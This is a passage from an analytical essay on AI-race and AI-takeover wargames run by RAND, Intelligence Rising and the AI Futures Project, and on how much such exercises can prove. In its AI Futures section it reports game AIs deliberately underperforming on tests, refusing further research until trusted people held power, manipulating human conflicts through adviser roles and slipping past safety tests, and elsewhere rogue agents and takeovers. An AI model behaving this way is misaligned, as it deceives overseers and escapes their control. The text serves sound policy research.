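Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is an exercise about a race to AGI. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players had to judge whether either claim was technically believable. Players also debated what was holding AI companies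 back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some saw an opportunity to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players were divided over whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to act aggressively and bypass the government's usual procedures. How much time players thought they had also depended on what they meant by AGI, so an apparent disagreement about policy could come from different definitions. An analyst who records only the players' recommendations would miss these reasons for their disagreement.

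Players also differed over which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down Chinese AI. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China. Better intelligence could help settle whether AGI brings a lasting advantage, but not how much risk to humanity a President should accept. Analysts should separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, because only those about facts can lead to a capability that a government could build.

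In Viral Uplift, the scenario that was run ten times, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that the players asked whether AI merely amplifies existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. The players also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This might be another no-regret option, since early warning also helps against natural outbreaks.

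RAND Europe developed the European exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and held one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government had been able to put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but pressuring a developer could not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

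RAND reports that the officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis instead of responding, so they wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. They had no independent way to assess the model's risks, so they had to rely on the developer's account, which might be biased. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The officials found specific advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad public warnings or silence. They also saw the crisis as a chance to win funding and political support for lasting improvements.

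RAND has since moved from comparing runs of one scenario to comparing scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, November 2026) brings together 26 games about economic disruption that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work very quickly, and the analysts concluded that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. Both claims are plausible, but neither is a forecast of unemployment.

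### Which decision points recur

The four security exercises had different crises and different central judgements.

| Exercise | Runs | Crisis | A judgement on which responses turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin, later traced to rogue AI agents | Who was responsible |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China's AGI programme and a US company's claim to have AGI | Whether the first to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage |
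| Viral Uplift | 10 | The accidental release of an AI-generated virus | Whether to restrict AI models or target dangerous groups |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminals' use of a state-backed model for cyberattacks | When the attacks become a national crisis |

Many of these judgements came from the scenario. In the European exercise, nobody had to consider whether China had attacked, because the briefing blamed criminals. The European officials did have to ask whether they faced a national crisis, but this question hardly arose in Robot Insurgency, where 26 deaths in one city left little doubt. The European officials' reluctance to act against the developer depended on the state having funded it. An analyst can identify such decision points by asking whether each would disappear if the designer changed one fact.

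The question of whom to believe about an AI system is harder to remove. Players in Robot Insurgency could not analyse the rogue agents, those in Two Moonshots could not verify the claims about AGI, and the European officials could not check what FlowGPT's developer told them. In all three exercises, the government also had to decide how to work with AI companies that knew more than it did. Cooperation with rivals also came up in all three. The European officials debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries.

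In RAND's exercises, groups on two continents asked for independent expertise on AI. RAND asks players about capabilities, so they can be expected to name some, but the question does not tell them which. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends expanding the government's AI expertise and making critical infrastructure more resilient. That paper comes from RAND too, so it is weaker support than the same advice from an unconnected group. Still, a government that could make only one of these preparations would have a good case for choosing a team that can examine an AI model without relying on its developer, since players wanted something like it in three quite different crises.

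## What repeated games about AI races and takeover have shown

RAND's designers write the crisis in advance, but in a game about an AI race, the players' decisions can cause one. Intelligence Rising's facilitators and the AI Futures Project have each run such games dozens of times.

### Three facilitators' memories of 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours in total. Avin ran 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. They left out games that used the policy tree they added in 2023, so the results describe what players do without a list of policies to choose from.

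Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on risks from AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 players. These groups included six student groups and six training courses outside universities, as well as the universities, think tanks and companies mentioned earlier. Of the 43 games, 21 were in the UK, seven were in the US and eight were fully online. No in-person game was in China, and most of the people playing China's leaders were European or American.

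The players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least ten games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. This probably made their moves more realistic. It also means most groups already knew the idea of an AI race before they played.

After each game, the facilitators were meant to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking how prominent eleven themes had been, but they did so for only 17 games, or 40 percent. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who was not a facilitator, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms as a reminder. Each then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision makers should know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines recur, and how running the games had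 changed their own views. In a session led by Saeri, the three facilitators put their answers on virtual sticky notes and grouped them, sorting the notes on recurring storylines into twelve clusters.

This method produces statements such as "often" and "in quite a few games" rather than counts. Facilitators are more likely to remember a nuclear war than an uneventful game in which a treaty held, so the dramatic patterns may be less common than they sound. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and their players tended to be young, educated and affluent. The teams represent only governments and very large companies. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks, although they have produced many of the most important advances in AI.

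### Racing, taking sides and stealing

When companies publish their research, they almost always end up racing each other. They poach each other's researchers and favour projects that will speed up later research. They also spend a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety matters, while putting off their own safety research or trying to get governments to pay for it.

The last step in the race is to deploy what the study calls radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to wait. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to wait, even though many players knew the arguments for it. This is partly due to the rules, since a team that waits may lose to a rival in the same turn. Stopping seems to be much easier before anyone has a finished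 system. Some groups did agree to pause before anyone had built AGI, and those games often went better.

Companies and governments usually form two blocs along national lines. China's government and the Chinese company often sit at the same table and plan their moves as one team without being told to. The US government has to win over its companies with resources or favourable regulation, and those companies deceive it more often than Chinese companies deceive their government. Late in the game, China tends to nationalise its company, while the US forms a public-private partnership that often leaves the company to decide when to deploy. The facilitators contribute to this difference by making a US nationalisation pass an extra check, which represents opposition in Congress or the courts. The obedience of Chinese companies may also reflect Western players' beliefs about China more than how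 those companies would behave.

Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. Teams stole research ideas or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and let a thief run a copy of it. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power and could steal its rival's work. The victims frequently found out only in the last turns.

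Several teams often deploy transformative AI at the same time, partly because of theft. Each team rolls separately for safety, and the story usually ends badly if any roll fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe. Two independent systems would both be safe 64 percent of the time, and three would all be safe only 51 percent of the time. So theft can make an AI takeover more likely, as well as changing who wins.

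### Late policies and broken promises

Governments in the game mostly respond to problems that AI has already caused. Some are still working on misinformation or data rules when companies are close to transformative AI. Others act firmly on AI safety early, then turn to other priorities. In one typical pattern, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The game shows that players rarely plan ahead even when they can. It is not evidence that companies will outpace governments, because the designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments plan for it.

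US elections, which a dice roll decides every two turns, also distract the government. The facilitators report that trust and agreements usually suffered when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. This is weak evidence about real administrations, because the facilitators also say that the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing one party to playing the other.

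In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The losing players feared that the winner's AI would permanently impose the winner's values on them, so they felt justified in taking enormous risks. In around a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed the American companies but did not stop them. A few games included nuclear strikes. War never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave everyone a reason to hurry.

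Teams agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly in only a few games. In some of these games, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the teams had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with many AI researchers cheated. Asking may have encouraged cheating, since a team that had never thought of it now had to consider it.

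The facilitators came to believe that an agreement must guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments, whoever builds transformative AI first. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided Western countries kept their autonomy, because they thought this outcome far better than a global catastrophe. But a promise of autonomy is hard to enforce, since the winner could break it once its AI was running. The facilitators suggest building safeguards into the AI itself and inspecting its development. This would require rivals to open their most sensitive technology to each other.

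### From a race to a war or a takeover

The study lists these patterns separately, but they fit together into a causal chain. Few games would include every step, and some would change the order.

| Step | How players sometimes broke the chain | What the game contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race towards transformative AI | They paused before anyone reached AGI | Only one team can win by deploying first |
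| Governments respond late and back their own companies | They recognised the danger early and built trust over several turns | Each team has only two policy actions per turn |
| A rival steals the leader's secrets | Governments and companies pooled their cyber defences | Cyber power is one of four resources |
| The trailing side attacks, or both sides hurry to deploy | They signed a treaty with strong verification | A team that falls behind has little to lose |
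| Somebody deploys an AI that may be unsafe | They coordinated safety research beforehand | A dice roll decides whether the AI is safe |

The chain can end in war at the fourth step or in an AI takeover at the fifth. A war can also lead to a takeover by making someone deploy an AI too soon. Breaking the chain at one step doesn't guarantee a good ending. Pooled defences sometimes failed, and the final dice roll was usually necessary even when a treaty had held. In almost every game, at least one team pushed for AI safety, but this was not enough unless other teams joined it.

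Players had the most options at the start. Pausing in the second turn requires a few companies to give up an uncertain future advantage. By the last turn, a team would have to give up a victory that seems close, and the teams may have spent several turns spying on each other. The facilitators saw many last-minute negotiations, but these rarely satisfied both governments.

### How one agreement fell apart

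In one online game, a treaty failed quickly. Two people played the United States, one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet, and Gruetzemacher facilitated. China's player had played before and began by secretly building up cyber power.

Over six simulated years, the United States negotiated the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the talks took place. The teams agreed to stop most research that would make AI more powerful and to share their safety research. But the treaty had no inspector and did not bind companies that nobody was playing, so those companies kept advancing. An early draft also required China to sign a no-hacking pledge and give up some cyber power. China's player left these requirements out of the final draft, apparently by accident, and the Americans signed in a hurry without noticing.

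China's cyber power then grew until China was close to winning the game outright. To prevent this, the United States secretly told Alphabet that it would ignore research on autonomous cyber weapons, which the treaty banned. Alphabet went further and began research that would lead to AGI. Its player reasoned that another company would eventually build AGI anyway, and that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety work. The player meant to keep the research secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, and announced it to everyone.

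The US team had already used both of its policy actions and had about two minutes to react. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. This left the company with a single unit of talent, and the company's roll for AGI failed. A new US president, elected partly because of the scandal, responded with nuclear weapons. China won anyway through its cyber power. It spent years checking the safety of its own AI, deployed it successfully and established communist rule over the world.

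Each decision made sense to the player who took it. The Americans allowed a limited breach to stop a rival from winning, and Alphabet used that breach as cover for a much larger one. An inspector might have caught the first breach, and a no-hacking clause, which the treaty lacked, might have removed the reason for it. The treaty also set no penalty for cheating, so China went straight from discovering the breach to launching an attack.

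The rules made this collapse more likely. China could win the game through a lead in cyber power, which gave the Americans a strong reason to cheat. One of the US players later decided it would have been better to let China win than to risk everyone losing, and wanted a version in which all the teams could win together. Gruetzemacher thought it unrealistic that Alphabet had broken the treaty openly, since a real company could probably have kept the work secret. A secret breach might have avoided the war, but then nobody would have stopped Alphabet from rolling for AGI with all its researchers.

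### What happens in the AI Futures games

The AI Futures Project has published much less about its results. *AI 2027* states that the scenario drew on about 25 exercises, while the group's *About Us* page puts the number at more than a dozen. That page describes the games' outcomes but gives no tally. It reports that most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments pay too little attention and lose power to the leading company, and sometimes the AI turns out to be misaligned. Cyberattacks occur in every game, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate into a third world war.

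Without a tally, nobody can say how often the AI takes over. Even a tally would need careful interpretation, because the organisers set the AI's goals partly by chance, as they did for Adler. If they raised the probability of a misaligned AI from one in three to two in three, there would probably be more takeovers even if everyone else played the same way.

The group first wrote the scenario's ending in which the race continues, because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then wrote a more hopeful ending, branching off from the same point, in which the leading company slows down. The two endings are therefore not a tally of outcomes or a fifty-fifty forecast.

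The players' behaviour can be more informative than the ending. In one game, the Western AI was on the humans' side, but the other players did not know this. Whenever they tested its abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. They were horrified and assumed it was misaligned, but its player later explained that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. In another game, the US government had taken over the leading company, and the American AI refused to do any more research on making AI more powerful until people it trusted were in charge. In both games, the humans had to decide whether to trust an AI that disobeyed them for what might have been good reasons. Intelligence Rising cannot produce this problem, because nobody plays the AI.

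### When America wants a pause, and when China does

One player took part in two variants of the AI Futures game that ended very differently. In the first, which resembled a proposal called Plan A, the US President was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", China's government was the worried and competent one instead, and would accept neither an AI takeover nor American dominance through AI. The other human players behaved much as the organisers would expect, and the AIs won easily.

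The player attributed the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States had most of the computing power, so it would probably win the race, with some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose and faced the same risk. When the United States proposed a pause, China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. But when China proposed a pause, it had nothing to offer a US government that did not fear a takeover. China couldn't even persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to back its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

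To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that a future under human control is worth 100 points and an AI takeover is worth nothing. In a race, the risk of a takeover is 30 percent, and if humans stay in control, the United States gets 90 points and China gets 10. A race is therefore worth 63 points to the United States and 7 to China, on average. Now suppose a pause cuts the risk to 5 percent. Both countries do better than in the race if the deal gives the United States between 67 and 92 of the 100 points, which leaves plenty of room for an agreement.

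In Optimal China, the US government ignores the risk of a takeover, so it thinks a race is worth the full 90 points. It will accept only a deal that gives it more than 90 and leaves China with less than 10. Such a deal would be better for China than a race, because the risk of a takeover would be lower. But it would mean American dominance, which China's government in this variant has ruled out, so there is no deal that both sides would accept.

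In this argument, how much the United States fears a takeover matters most. China could try to change US views by producing evidence that the AI is dangerous. It could also make racing less attractive, for example by threatening the supply of chips from Taiwan. If such a threat cut the expected value of racing for the United States from 90 points to 60, a deal would become possible again. But the threat might also start the kind of war that ends many games of Intelligence Rising. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and pushed harder for a deal early, so a better player in China's role might have changed the result.

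The two games differed in other ways too:

- The first variant began with a US leader who wanted a pause and was able to organise one. It was therefore a better test of what happens after a pause than of whether governments can agree on one.
- In Optimal China, the AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem.
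- The AIs in Optimal China were very persuasive. Everyone important had an AI adviser, and the AIs used conflicts between humans to get what they wanted. The player who compared the games was not sure that real AIs would be so persuasive.
- Optimal China started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate. During the game, missiles also destroyed many data centres, which made Taiwan's chip production even more important.

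One run of each variant is too few to tell how much each difference mattered. A fairer comparison would use the same AI goals, starting date and AI player in both variants and change only which government was worried. The organisers could also try a version in which both governments were worried. If the bargaining argument is right, they should agree easily.

Plan A is also what the organisers recommend. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes it as a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI down. It appears in AI 2040, a longer scenario that Lawfare calls a policy roadmap. Kokotajlo and the other writers wanted to test their proposal by describing in detail how it might work, including how both countries would make their AI research far more transparent. They might see a game in which humans pause and win as support for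 the plan, but Optimal China shows how it could fail if the United States did not want it.

### Where the two sets of games agree

The two groups of designers built quite different games, so results that appear in both deserve more attention. Some of these results could still come from assumptions the designers or players share.

| Result | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures games | Could shared assumptions explain it? |
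|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and hacking | Among the most common events | Cyberattacks in every game, and a theft before play begins | Largely, because both designs make hacking important from the start |
| Conflict over Taiwan | China seized chip factories in around a third of recent games | An invasion in some games | Partly, because players know how many chips Taiwan makes |
| Military escalation | The losing side attacked in quite a few games | Missile strikes in Optimal China and a world war in a few games | Partly, because both games treat the first superhuman AI as a decisive prize |
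| Pauses help | Games with an early pause often went better | The humans won after pausing | Partly, because the designers believe that safety research needs more time |

The match on theft is the least informative, because the AI Futures games begin after China has stolen the leading US model. They are therefore not evidence that such a theft is plausible, though it may well be, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that it was "quite plausible". In Intelligence Rising, players at least choose to steal, but the game gives every team cyber power and encourages them to use it.

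The games differ in where the main danger comes from. In Intelligence Rising, it comes mostly from competition between people, and a dice roll at the end stands in for the AI. In the AI Futures games, the AI can make plans and exploit human conflicts. A treaty that stops governments from attacking each other might be enough for a good ending in Intelligence Rising but still let the AI win in the AI Futures games.

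They also give China very different chances. In Intelligence Rising, China can win through nationalisation, cyber power and close cooperation with its companies, and the players representing it often take safety at least as seriously as the American side does. *AI 2027* assumes that by August 2027 China has only 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, while US companies have 70 percent. China also asks for an arms control treaty there and the United States shows no interest, much as in Optimal China. The game's result therefore partly reflects a judgement the organisers had already made.

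Escalation is probably the most useful result the two games share, because nobody tells the losing side to attack in either one. But in both, the players believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first may control the future. Organisers could test how much this belief drives the attacks by telling some groups that a country six months behind will still be able to defend itself. If the losing side keeps attacking, governments would have reason to worry about any close race. If the attacks stop, it would matter a great deal whether leaders think their country can survive coming second, and they could discuss that with their rivals long before anyone builds such an AI.

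## How much an exercise can prove

In both sets of games about AI races, the losing side sometimes attacked the side that was ahead. A reader could conclude that such an attack is possible, that governments have no plan for it, that leaders who are losing such a race tend to attack, or that an attack has a particular probability. These claims need different evidence, and a tabletop exercise can supply it for only some of them.

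### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a tabletop exercise can give |
|---|---|---|
| This path is possible | One complete sequence of events, with every step checked against technical and legal facts | The sequence, but not the check |
| This plan has a gap | One case in which the plan fails, checked against the real plan | Often everything except the final check |
| People in this role tend to choose this | Many independent groups of suitable people facing the same choice | A suggestion from a few runs, or good evidence from an experiment with many |
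| This outcome has such a probability | Comparable past cases, or forecasters with a record of accuracy | Almost nothing |

Exercises are best at finding gaps. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) calls the knowledge from games "indicative", because at best it points to possibilities and to some links between causes and effects. But Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, makes an exception for certain discoveries. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. Another game revealed that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Officials could check both facts afterwards, so it hardly mattered that the disaster and the assault were imaginary.

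The same reasoning helps separate the stronger findings of an AI exercise from the weaker ones. The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency were fictional, but the players really did not know which infrastructure to unplug first. Their pessimism about stopping the agents is weaker evidence because it came largely from the scenario.

One game can show that a path is possible, if somebody checks the steps. In the game of Intelligence Rising where the Singapore Agreement collapsed, players with understandable motives went from a treaty to a nuclear strike, which makes the political steps believable. But a referee's ruling cannot settle whether a company could develop AGI in secret, because that is a technical question.

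Claims about what people tend to choose need evidence from many groups and a record of their reasons. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?* (Ellison and Shepherd, 2024) points out that players can reach identical decisions from different understandings of the situation. One President might shut down an AI out of fear of a takeover and another out of fear of the voters. The results would show the same decision, but only the second President would change course if the public came to like the AI.

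Exercises are worst at estimating probabilities, because the designer fixes much of what the probability depends on. For a scenario like Robot Insurgency, one could write:

P(takeover) = P(an AI escapes) × P(it spreads worldwide, if it escapes) × P(people fail to regain control, if it spreads)

The scenario sets the first two terms to 1, so the sessions can provide evidence only about the last. If the real values of the first two were 10 and 20 percent, the probability of a takeover by this route would be 2 percent even if every committee failed to regain control. These values are invented, and an official could not learn from the exercise whether they are too high or too low.

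### What four runs or 43 games can support

RAND's report on Robot Insurgency says of several findings that they came up in all four exercises. This sounds conclusive, but four is a small number. If a concern would come up in a share *p* of all the runs RAND could hold, the chance that it comes up in every one of *n* independent runs is *p*ⁿ. To find the lowest rate that is still compatible with a clean sweep, at one-sided 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

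*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

With four runs, *p* is 0.05^(1/4), or 47 percent, so a concern that came up in all four might come up in slightly less than half of all runs. The lower limit is 37 percent for three runs, 61 percent for six and 74 percent for ten. To raise it above 95 percent, RAND would need the concern to come up in 59 runs out of 59.

The formula assumes that each run is an independent trial of the same exercise. RAND adjusted the scenario between runs, and the same organisation recruited every group, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Smith and colleagues will not analyse trends or judge which policies are best until they have enough runs of a single scenario.

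A larger number of games helps less than it seems to when the same few people run them. If one facilitator tends to rule that secret projects succeed, that tendency affects every game the facilitator runs. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for groups of similar observations:

*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the number of games and *m* is the number each facilitator runs. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike one facilitator's games are than games in general. It is 0 if the facilitator makes no difference and 1 if all of a facilitator's games have the same result.

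If the three facilitators of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had each run an equal share, *m* would be 14.3. With a correlation ρ of 0.2, the effective number of games would then be 43 / (1 + 13.3 × 0.2), or about 12. The real shares differed somewhat, and the value of ρ is an assumption because nobody has measured it. The result depends heavily on ρ.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of games |
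|---|---|
| 0 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6 |

Suppose a treaty collapsed in half of the games. With 43 independent games, the margin of error on that share would be about 15 percentage points either way. If the 43 games are only as informative as 12 independent ones, the margin is about 29 points, so the true share could be from roughly a fifth to four fifths. The actual uncertainty is greater still, because the facilitators relied largely on memory.

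More games with the same three facilitators would not help much, because the effective number of games can never exceed 3/ρ, which is 15 at the assumed correlation. If ten facilitators had shared the same 43 games, the effective number would have been about 26. An organiser with a limited budget should therefore train new facilitators, ideally recruited from outside the designers' circle, before adding more sessions.

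### Errors that more runs do not remove

Some errors push every run in the same direction. More runs then make the wrong answer look more certain.

Letting players choose whether to attend can skew an exercise's results. Suppose 20 percent of senior officials take AI takeover seriously, and 40 percent of those officials accept an invitation to an exercise about it, compared with 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 invited officials, 80 worried ones and 80 unworried ones will attend, so half the players will be worried, compared with a fifth of all the officials. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that the game's groups were found by word of mouth, and that at least 39 of the 43 games included some players with expert knowledge of AI. Such players may make better moves, but their alarm is weak evidence of how a typical cabinet would react.

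When the designers also run the game and write the findings, their expectations can influence what the rules reward, how they rule on moves with uncertain outcomes, and which events they report. This can happen without an honest designer noticing. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming (2017)* recommends an independent review board with the power to examine everything from the objectives to the analysis. It also advises organisers to let sponsors play only Red (the opposing side), never Blue (their own side) or the referee. An AI company testing its emergency plan could follow this advice by having its executives play the rogue AI while outsiders try to carry out the plan.

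Players also have nothing real to lose. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke's remark that nobody can duplicate the strain on a commander making a decision in combat. A player who orders the shutdown of every American data centre will not have to answer to hospitals, shareholders or voters, so drastic measures are easier to take in a game than in life. Promises are also easier to break, because the damage to a player's reputation ends with the exercise.

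An exercise's findings can simply repeat its designer's assumptions. A post on the USNI Blog notes that organisers can get the outcome they want by making some planning assumptions untouchable or giving some variables too much weight, and that people also do this unknowingly. The test for decision points also applies to findings, so a finding is suspect if changing one fact in the briefing would make it disappear. The finding that governments need to act within days would disappear if the briefing gave them months, but the finding that officials disagree about who may order a shutdown would probably remain.

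Rubel uses the term "game artifacts" for defects in a simulation that distort its causes and effects, such as an umpire looking up a battle in the wrong table. The war that ended the Singapore Agreement began with a very similar error, when Alphabet's player announced the company's secret AGI research by mistake. Although real companies leak too, Rubel warns against counting such a mistake as realism when the designers did not build it into the game. The organisers should mark everything that followed from the mistake, including the nuclear strike, before anyone uses the game as evidence about treaties.

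Vividness affects the people who hear about the exercise as well as the players. A story becomes more convincing as it gains detail, but each added step makes it less likely. If a path to takeover has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole path has about a 33 percent chance. Anyone who has sat through all five steps may find that figure hard to believe. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, suggests that role-play would be compelling to decision makers because its predictions are vivid and detailed. Armstrong counts this as an advantage, which it is when the prediction is right. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, describes how a single American wargame, Proud Prophet, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983. The outcome shocked the participants and contributed to a change in US policy. The new policy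 may well have been wiser, but the participants' shock doesn't show that the wargame was strong evidence.

How far a session should change someone's mind about a claim depends on how much less likely its ending would be if the claim were false. Suppose a player thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI takeover is a serious danger. The player expects 90 percent of sessions to end in takeover if the danger is serious, and 80 percent if it isn't, because the designers chose a powerful AI. After a session that ends in takeover, the player should raise the estimate from 10 percent to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or about 11 percent. Organisers could ask players how likely they think the danger is before and after the game. If the average jumps from 10 to 40 percent, most of the increase came from the experience of playing.

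Exercises can still be useful despite these limits. In *Professional Wargaming*, Curry (2020) finds that many past professional military games contained major errors and infers that current games about future conflicts have similar flaws, but still considers such games a useful tool.

### Role-play as a forecasting method

The best evidence that role-play can anticipate real decisions comes from Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by Dutch artists. Each participant received a written description of the conflict and a short list of possible decisions, including the one the parties actually made.

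Some participants simply judged which decision was most likely. Green also recruited 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, who made 99 forecasts. The role-players, mostly university students, each took one part, met the others in character and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Each group's decision counted as one forecast, so it took 933 people to produce 158 forecasts.

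Critics objected that some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore kept five of the original six conflicts and added three of kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to predict: an employee's grievance over pay, a telecommunications takeover, and a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates.

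| Method | Correct in the 2002 study | Correct in the 2005 study |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 27% | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 31% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Role-play | 64% | 62% |

Interaction seems to matter more than thinking about the other side. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked people to put themselves in each party's shoes without acting anything out. Students were right 33 percent of the time and naval postgraduates 31 percent, compared with 28 percent for chance. Groups who acted out the roles scored 60 percent. The one conflict in which game theorists beat the role-players also suggests that interaction matters. It concerned a drug company's board, and nobody played the consumers on the other side, so the board had nobody to negotiate with.

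*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability (2016)*, a blog's summary of the debate, describes the critics' other objections. Bolton challenged the way Green had tested game theory and argued that designing a role-play already requires some knowledge of it. Wright suggested that acting in a role helps people see how their own experience of conflict applies. Some reviewers called the sample of participants too small, and Armstrong replied that a survey of expert opinion needs only five to 20 experts. He also examined the small number of conflicts and the risk that participants behaved as the researchers hoped. Role-play kept its advantage when he dropped conflicts one at a time, and he thought the game theorists had the stronger motive to look good because they had given their names.

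The main weakness is still the small number of conflicts. Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts of the later study, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. But eight conflicts chosen by one researcher and his collaborator are weak evidence for a general rule. Armstrong had gathered much of the original data and was not a neutral judge of it, but he called for a replication by somebody who expected game theory to win.

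Forecasters can also compare a conflict with similar past ones in a structured way, which takes fewer resources than role-play. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people who did this were right 45 percent of the time. An AI takeover has no close precedent, so forecasters would have little to compare it with.

The most encouraging result for AI exercises is that students with almost nothing at stake did so well, so low stakes and inexperienced players evidently do not ruin role-play. But the 62 percent figure does not apply to AI exercises. Green's groups made a single choice from a short list, in a dispute between people whose circumstances an informed observer had described. Players in an AI exercise make a series of open-ended choices in invented circumstances, and one of the parties may be a machine. Even if groups were right 62 percent of the time at each step, and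 the steps were independent, they would get four in a row right only 15 percent of the time. The studies give some reason to trust how players respond to a particular offer or threat early in a game, but very little reason to trust how the game ends.

They also suggest an easy improvement, which is to combine forecasts from several groups. When Green did this with the role-play groups, the result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. An organiser who cares about one decision, such as whether a government would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, could put just that decision to ten small groups instead of building a single afternoon-long exercise around it.

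### Changing one thing at a time

Experimental wargames vary one factor at a time, like other alternative conditions games, but are simple enough to run with many groups. Researchers might give only half the groups an AI adviser, for example. Rautenbach, who wants to use these games to study AI advice in nuclear crises, says the simpler rules allow dozens or even hundreds more playthroughs than a traditional wargame. Rautenbach compares them to chess, where strict rules leave plenty of room for creativity.

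Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, argues that games can test hypotheses, though many wargamers believe they can only suggest them. Rubel is more cautious, but accepts that researchers have obtained valid statistical data on how military staffs communicate by running simple games many times.

Take the earlier question of whether a President is slower to shut down a runaway AI when a Chinese competitor is only a month behind. Suppose that 80 percent of groups order the shutdown when the competitor is two years behind and 50 percent when it is a month behind. The standard formula for the number of groups needed in each version is:

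*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

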